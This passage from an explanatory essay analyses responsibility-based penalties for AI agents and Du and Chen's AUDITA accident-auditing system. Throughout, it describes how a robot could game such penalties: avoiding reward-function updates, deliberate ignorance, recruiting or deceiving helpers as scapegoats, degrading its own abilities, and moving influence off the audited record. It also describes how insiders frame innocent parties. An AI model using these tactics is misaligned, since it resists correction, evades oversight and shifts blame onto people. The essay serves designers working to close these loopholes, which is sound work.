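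The robot might still resist a stricter model. If it considers how an update will change its later behavior, it has a reason to keep the model it has. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user, who would update its reward function, and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to seek or avoid an update, so it passes the user on its way and then collects diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That may not hold in a storeroom where people also use the causal model to decide who pays for a broken vase, since the robot could then care about their decisions.

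If a program must learn the causal model, the designer can train it on prediction alone and keep the penalty out of its objective. Someone other than the robot should then decide what data to collect, including tests with dummy vases in which only one party is careless. Alternatively, the designer could adapt a method that Everitt and colleagues discuss, which uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The penalty would similarly use the causal model that the program would have learned under that policy. The robot couldn't then gain by gathering misleading data, but the program would have to predict what it would have learned, which may take a lot of computation.

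The designer can also make the program predict more than breakages, such as whose push lands. If a camera records this, the simpler model of the preempted vase makes worse predictions than the detailed one. This doesn't help when several models fit everything that anyone could record.

Deliberate ignorance needs a different defence. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function can withhold reward until the evidence shows that the agent has completed its task, which gives the agent a reason to produce that evidence. A penalty based on blame gives the agent a reason to avoid evidence, since evidence that someone is nearby raises the penalty. The designer could instead calculate the penalty as if a person were behind the door unless the robot has looked. Going fast without looking would then be worth $2 - 10 = -8$, and looking would be worth 1.8. The robot would look every time, even if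 the penalty for looking were almost 1.8. However, a robot with many such rules might spend much of its time watching people.

### Charging the highest degree

A stricter defence is to charge the robot according to the least favourable model that fits the data. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models that fit, the penalty is

$$10 \cdot \max_{M \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{dr}_M.$$

The robot then gets a penalty of 10 for the preempted vase, because the detailed model fits the data and assigns the robot responsibility of degree 1. Adding a lenient model to the set doesn't change this. Keeping the data ambiguous doesn't help the robot either. In the example with four equations, it gets a penalty of 10 for as long as $B = R$ remains possible. If only the person's bump could in fact break the vase, the robot would even have a reason to gather evidence that it wasn't responsible.

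However, for almost any event, there may be a model that fits and implicates the robot. Suppose the person breaks a vase on one visit in ten, whether the robot moves around or stands still. Let $U$ be a whole number from 1 to 10, chosen uniformly at random. In one model that fits, the vase breaks when $U = 1$ if the robot moves, and when $U = 2$ if it stands still. In this model, the robot's movements affect when the person is careless but not how often.

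Data on breakage rates can't rule this model out. Under the model, any vase that breaks would have survived if the robot had made the other choice, so the robot's degree of responsibility is 1. The robot is therefore penalized 10 for every vase the person breaks, or 1 per visit on average. Moving more or less doesn't reduce this penalty, but locking the person out or taking the vases away does, so the robot again has an incentive to be clingy.

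The designer could exclude such models by assuming monotonicity, but that would also assign the robot no responsibility in some cases where its choice did matter, such as the choice between two shelves. It may be more workable to penalize the robot for its highest degree of responsibility across a short list of models that the owner and the designer have agreed on. If the list contains the detailed and simpler models of the preempted vase, the robot gets a penalty of 10 for its own push and none for standing still while the person breaks something. But the designer then again relies on people to choose suitable models, and the robot must not be able to influence which models are on the list.

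## Whether an agent can act so that others become the causes

Suppose the causal model is correct and the robot has no influence over it. The robot can still lower its penalty by changing the facts the model describes, such as who else takes part or what would have happened if its first attempt had failed.

### Planning to try again

In the example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, the assassin's degree of responsibility for the death fell from 1 to 1/2 because the assassin was ready to poison the water a second time.

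An agent's degree of responsibility falls as its number of fallbacks grows. If the assassin has $n$ further chances and would use any of them, the modeller has to hold $n$ later actions fixed before the death depends on the first poisoning, so the degree is $1/(n+1)$. A robot that knocks over a vase at the first opportunity, but would otherwise have done so at any of nine later moments, would therefore be penalised for only a tenth of a vase. The fallbacks reduce the penalty even though the robot never has to use them.

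Triantafyllou and colleagues' repaired formula removes the discount by not counting the agent's own actions in the size of the contingency. The determined assassin has one action in the cause and $n$ in the contingency, so the degree of responsibility is $1/(1 + n - n) = 1$, however many fallbacks there are.

Two older methods also give the assassin a share of 1. Under the but-for test, the poisoning and the later decisions to leave the water alone are all part of the cause, and all are the assassin's. Under Chockler and Halpern's original formula, holding the later actions fixed changes nothing, because the assassin did leave the water alone.

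A robot in training might not find this loophole. A training method that reinforces only the actions a robot took can't directly reinforce a fallback that it never used. A method that compares whole policies could reinforce such a fallback if the program that computes the penalty has information about what each policy would have done.

### Arranging for others to act

The repair removes only the agent's own actions from the count. Suppose the robot asks a second robot to stand by and knock the vase over if the first one misses. The second robot never moves, but the modeller has to hold it still, so the first robot's degree of responsibility is $1/(1+1-0) = 1/2$. The original formula still gives 1, because the second robot actually did stand still.

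If the helpers act as well, both formulas give the robot a lower degree. When $n$ others bump the shelf at the same moment and any one bump would have been enough, the robot's degree and its Shapley share are both $1/(n+1)$. Suppose the penalty is 10 times the degree and carelessness saves the robot time worth 3. A careless robot acting alone has a net loss of 7, but with three helpers its penalty falls to 2.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5.

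The four charges still add up to 10, so this works only if somebody else bears the rest. Helpers who face the same penalty and gain nothing from carelessness would want 2.50 each to take part. The robot would have to give them 7.50 in total, leaving it 7 worse off, the same as if it had acted alone. It gains by recruiting people, who face no penalty, or machines that it can deceive. This is another form of scapegoating, but it reduces the robot's penalty instead of removing it.

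A correct model can catch the recruiting, because asking for help is also something the robot did. Let $Q = 1$ if the robot asks, and suppose the helpers bump the shelf only if it does:

$$P_i = Q, \qquad B = \max(R, P_1, \ldots, P_n).$$

The vase survives if the robot neither bumps the shelf nor asks for help, and changing only one of these actions isn't enough. The two actions together therefore form one cause, and because both are the robot's, its share is 2/2 however many helpers it recruited. A second cause consists of the robot's bump and the bumps of all $n$ helpers, and the robot's share of it is $1/(n+1)$. The repaired formula averages the robot's shares across causes, using weights that the designer chooses. With nine helpers and equal weights, the robot's degree is $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. The designer can keep the helpers from lowering this degree by putting all the weight on the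 cause in which the robot's share is largest, though Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced the average to reflect how many causes an agent takes part in.

The robot could also wait until other people are careless for their own reasons. The model then contains no request, and the degree of responsibility is $1/(n+1)$. This seems less worrying, because the vase would have broken even without the robot.

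Some stricter tests of responsibility are easier to escape. If an agent is responsible only when it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, the robot escapes responsibility as long as one other person in the room could also have broken the vase. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term responsibility gap for outcomes that violate a rule but for which nobody is responsible under this test. The paper examines whether the gap can be closed by a further level of responsibility, which applies to agents who could have prevented the gap itself. A robot that let a clumsy visitor into the storeroom might be one of these agents.

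In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), an agent is actively responsible only if its actions were enough to guarantee the outcome. In one example, the first agent isn't actively responsible for a collision because the second could have waited. Under this test, a robot could leave a vase on the edge of a shelf and escape active responsibility for its fall because somebody might have moved it.

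### Becoming less able to help

An agent can also lower its responsibility by reducing what it could have done. In Mu and Najib's example of a snowy junction, when neither car brakes, the first car has the larger Shapley share (0.64 compared with 0.24) because it has better brakes.

Suppose the first car lets its brakes wear until they fail with probability 0.6, like the second car's. If both cars brake, they now crash with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, up from 0.12. The first car's share becomes

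$$\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.36) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.32.$$

The first car has halved its share of responsibility by neglecting its brakes. The second car's share has risen from 0.24 to 0.32, although it did nothing differently. The shares still add up to the avoidable part of the risk, a property that Mu and Najib prove and consider fair. But that part has shrunk from 0.88 to 0.64, because the worn brakes have made some of the risk unavoidable, and unavoidable risk counts as bad luck.

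As with recruiting, the remedy is to start the model earlier. If maintaining the brakes is one of the first car's choices, the lowest achievable risk is again 0.12 and the car's share returns to 0.64. But each remedy adds variables, and the designer must anticipate the trick.

### Adding duties to causes

A designer could instead ask whether each party did what it was supposed to do. Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University take this approach in *AUDITA*, published in August 2026. The paper describes a system for investigating accidents that involve AI agents, robots and human supervisors.

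Each party signs its messages and includes in each one its intended effect and a list of the earlier messages it responds to. The system stores these messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident, the operator specifies the outcome to explain, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person.

The system first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual causation to the rest, and uses the formula for that definition to calculate each message's degree of responsibility. Each party gets the highest degree among its messages. For each proposed cause, the system then reruns the incident without it, and reports the cause only if the risk falls by a set margin.

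Discarding ineffective commands gives a good answer for the preempted vase. The person's push never reached the vase, so the system drops it before looking for causes. The robot's push is then an ordinary but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, and the person's degree is 0. Without this first step, the same formula gives the robot a degree of 1/2. The system needs a reliable record of whose push reached the vase, but it doesn't need a ranking of worlds.

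Degrees of responsibility are less helpful when agents pass on instructions. In one of Du and Chen's test cases, an instruction passes through four agents. The second introduces an error, the others relay what they receive, and an accident follows. All four have degree 1, since removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Du and Chen call this involvement and distinguish it from culpability. A party is culpable only if it has a degree above 0 and also broke a duty that the operator registered in advance. In this case, only the second agent broke such a duty.

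In the joint vase example, suppose the storeroom has a rule against carrying boxes past the shelf, which the person breaks and the robot follows. Both are involved with degree 1, but only the person is culpable. If instead the robot alone causes the damage, the system still reports the person's breach but clears the person of the breakage.

A failure to act becomes a variable in the model only if a registered duty required the action. So the robot isn't a cause every time it fails to catch something, and the ninety-nine doctors who were never assigned to the sick boy aren't causes. Halpern and Hitchcock used a ranking of worlds to decide which omissions count, but a list of duties is probably easier to write and check.

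### What the record can prove

For their guarantees, Du and Chen assume that the auditor can re-run the incident exactly, that all influence between the parties goes through the record, and that nobody steals a signing key. A program must also be able to check whether a party met each duty from the messages that party sent, the required actions it failed to take, and the messages it received. Other parties' statements about that party don't count as evidence of its conduct.

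Under these conditions, Du and Chen's main theorem is that the system never finds a party culpable if that party's recorded conduct met its duties, whatever the other parties do. They acknowledge that this guarantee follows from how they built the system, but it still matters because degrees of responsibility alone offer no such protection. Du and Chen show that insiders with valid keys can behave so that a party who followed every rule becomes a true cause of an accident. Better record-keeping can't prevent this, since the causal claim about that party is correct.

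A second theorem concerns the insiders' departures from the reference policy that the operator declares for each party. If these departures raised an innocent party's degree of responsibility, some smallest set of them caused the increase. The auditor finds this set by applying the 2015 definition again, with the accident's dependence on the innocent party as the outcome and the departures as the candidate causes. The same formula as before gives each insider a degree of responsibility for the framing. Anyone can check the result by re-running the incident with those departures undone.

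Insiders might try to use this second analysis to frame somebody else. A further theorem extends the protection to the second analysis and to any analysis of that analysis, so a party whose departures broke no duty is never culpable for framing anyone.

Destroying evidence doesn't clear a guilty party either. Suppose either of two commands would have been enough to cause an accident, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and somebody deletes one from the sealed record. The system then reports a range of 1/2 to 1 for the other party and names the sender of the missing message. Deleting messages can widen a guilty party's range, but the upper end never falls below the original degree.

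The last theorem sets a limit on what any auditor can do if it works only from the record. An agent can follow all its duties and still cause harm through an honest mistake. If such mistakes happen, no standard can both clear all dutiful conduct and catch every harmful wrong answer, because it would have to clear and condemn the same agent. To catch every wrong answer without condemning correct ones, the auditor would have to solve the original task.

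Du and Chen also prove that adding irrelevant departures to the analysis of a framing changes nobody's degree. Helpers who each could have caused the accident are not irrelevant, so they still lower one another's degrees. In Du and Chen's test cases, $w$ such parties get $1/w$ each. But culpability requires only a degree above 0, so recruiting helpers clears nobody, and each helper's signed message remains in the record.

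### How well the system did

Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models solving maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. They injected faults and collected the resulting failures in three sets. They measured responsibility error, which adds up the differences between each party's reported degree of responsibility and the correct degree.

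The second test was CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory accidents based on 42 public records of real ones. It includes cases of overdetermination, preemption and omission. The table gives the error for each method, with the average over five accident structures in the last column.

| Method | Teams of language models | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 | – |
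| Causes and duties, with the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Causes only | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language-model judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The judge did badly on the teams partly because it names a single culprit, and in 138 of 145 failures a solver and the aggregator were both causes. The judge also named somebody in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none". Audita did not name anybody in any of them.

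The causes-only row is the most informative for a designer choosing between definitions. It shows that the system's lead on the language-model teams came from the duties. Without them, the system did no better on those teams than the but-for test, which removes one message at a time, and it did worse than the Shapley value. The correct answers in this test assign responsibility only to parties that broke a duty, so a method that doesn't use the duties was bound to do poorly.

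The lead over the Shapley value is also modest, at 0.064. That isn't much larger than the variation between the three sets of failures, which had standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.042 for the two methods. With the smallest language model, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 compared with 0.111.

The perfect score on the simulated accidents doesn't show that the system uses the right definitions, because the researchers computed the correct answers from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and the registered duties, which the system also uses. Somebody who prefers Shapley shares would score the same accidents differently. The score does help to rule out programming errors, because they used a separate program that shared no code with the system.

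None of the 42 accident records contained an overdetermined accident, so such cases may be rare in practice. When several things had gone wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Du and Chen took their overdetermined cases from law and philosophy. Records of industrial robots may be a poor guide to AI agents, though, because many copies of one agent can easily do the same harmful thing at once.

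To test the protection against framing, the researchers simulated 600 incidents in which insiders tried to shift blame. In every incident, the innocent party's involvement rose to 1.0, its culpability stayed at 0, and the system identified the insider. The researchers derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the test shows that the system behaves as the proofs predict, but not how it would perform against attackers who used other methods.

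The system is practical only for small incidents because computation time roughly doubles with each additional candidate message. Eight candidates took just under a second and 14 took about a minute, so 20 would take more than an hour. That long may be acceptable after a serious accident but not at every step of training.

### From an audit to a penalty

Du and Chen built their system to inform people who decide a case after the event, and distinguish this from shaping rewards during training. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) draw a related distinction between backward responsibility, which concerns one course of events that has already happened, and forward responsibility, which covers every course of events that could happen. They prove a formal link between the two for players who never forget what they have seen and done.

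The designer computes a penalty by looking back at one incident at a time, but the robot learns from it a policy that affects all future incidents. For example, an investigator can treat a car's worn brakes as a fact about the day of the crash, but a designer who does the same when computing the penalty gives the next car a reason to skip maintenance.

An agent can try to minimize its responsibility without being evasive. Parker and colleagues argue that an agent that minimizes the responsibility it expects to bear for violating a value will do as much as it can to satisfy that value, because it would expect to be responsible if it could have done more. But their test for responsibility takes what other people do as given, so the argument doesn't extend to an agent that changes what they do.

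If the designer penalizes involvement, a robot that follows every rule can still receive the full penalty because of how others respond to it. The innocent party would have received the full penalty in all of the 600 incidents. A robot trained this way would have a reason to avoid doing anything that others might react to, or to keep others away, which is a form of clinginess.

If the designer penalizes only culpability, a robot that does its duty receives no penalty, whatever others do. The proof covers every strategy that insiders with valid keys could use, so if its assumptions hold, it should also cover strategies that other agents learn in training. This is an advantage over a penalty that researchers have tested only against the tricks they thought of.

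The drawback is that the agent is not penalized for any side effect that no duty mentions. A register of duties is also the kind of list that impact penalties were meant to replace. The choice of duties strongly affects the results. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An operator can publish the standard beside each verdict so that people can dispute it, but a robot in training will still learn whatever behavior the standard fails to prohibit.

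A penalty for culpability also ignores honest mistakes. That seems fair when deciding liability for an accident, but a robot that follows every rule and still breaks vases would have no incentive to improve. An auditor has to infer the mistake from the record, but a designer using a simulator can see that the vase broke. The designer could therefore apply the full penalty to damage that involves a breach and a smaller one to other damage. The smaller penalty would bring back some clinginess, but less than a full penalty for involvement would.

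Duties can remove the benefit of recruiting helpers if the designer gives every culpable party the same penalty, regardless of degree. The careless robot with three helpers then receives a penalty of 10 instead of 2.50. If all four broke a duty, their penalties total 40 for one vase. Excessive penalties were a problem in the case of the two robots breaking eggs because they discouraged a worthwhile task. They should do less harm here, since the designer wants nobody to break the duty.

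A designer could use the degree of responsibility for framing to penalize some scapegoating directly. The penalty would apply when a robot made the breakage depend on somebody else, even if the robot's own conduct didn't cause the breakage. But the designer would need to specify a reference policy for the robot, which is much the same as choosing a baseline.

This charge also applies only if the other party followed the rules. Suppose the robot persuades a person to carry boxes past the shelf, against the rule, and the vase breaks. The person is culpable. The robot's message is a cause of the breakage, so the robot is involved, but it is culpable only if one of its duties forbids that kind of persuasion. Whoever writes the duties therefore has to judge which influence is acceptable, a judgement Turner wanted to avoid.

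Training would probably do the most damage to the assumption that all influence goes through the record. When the researchers deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between parties off the record, the system missed 0.157 of the responsibility. It never assigned anyone too much responsibility in 1,200 trials, so an investigator would lose some findings but could trust the rest. A robot that was penalized less for unrecorded influence would have a reason to use more of it, and to use it where it mattered most. In a storeroom, a robot can do this without a secret channel or any message, by leaving a trolley in somebody's path to change what that person does.
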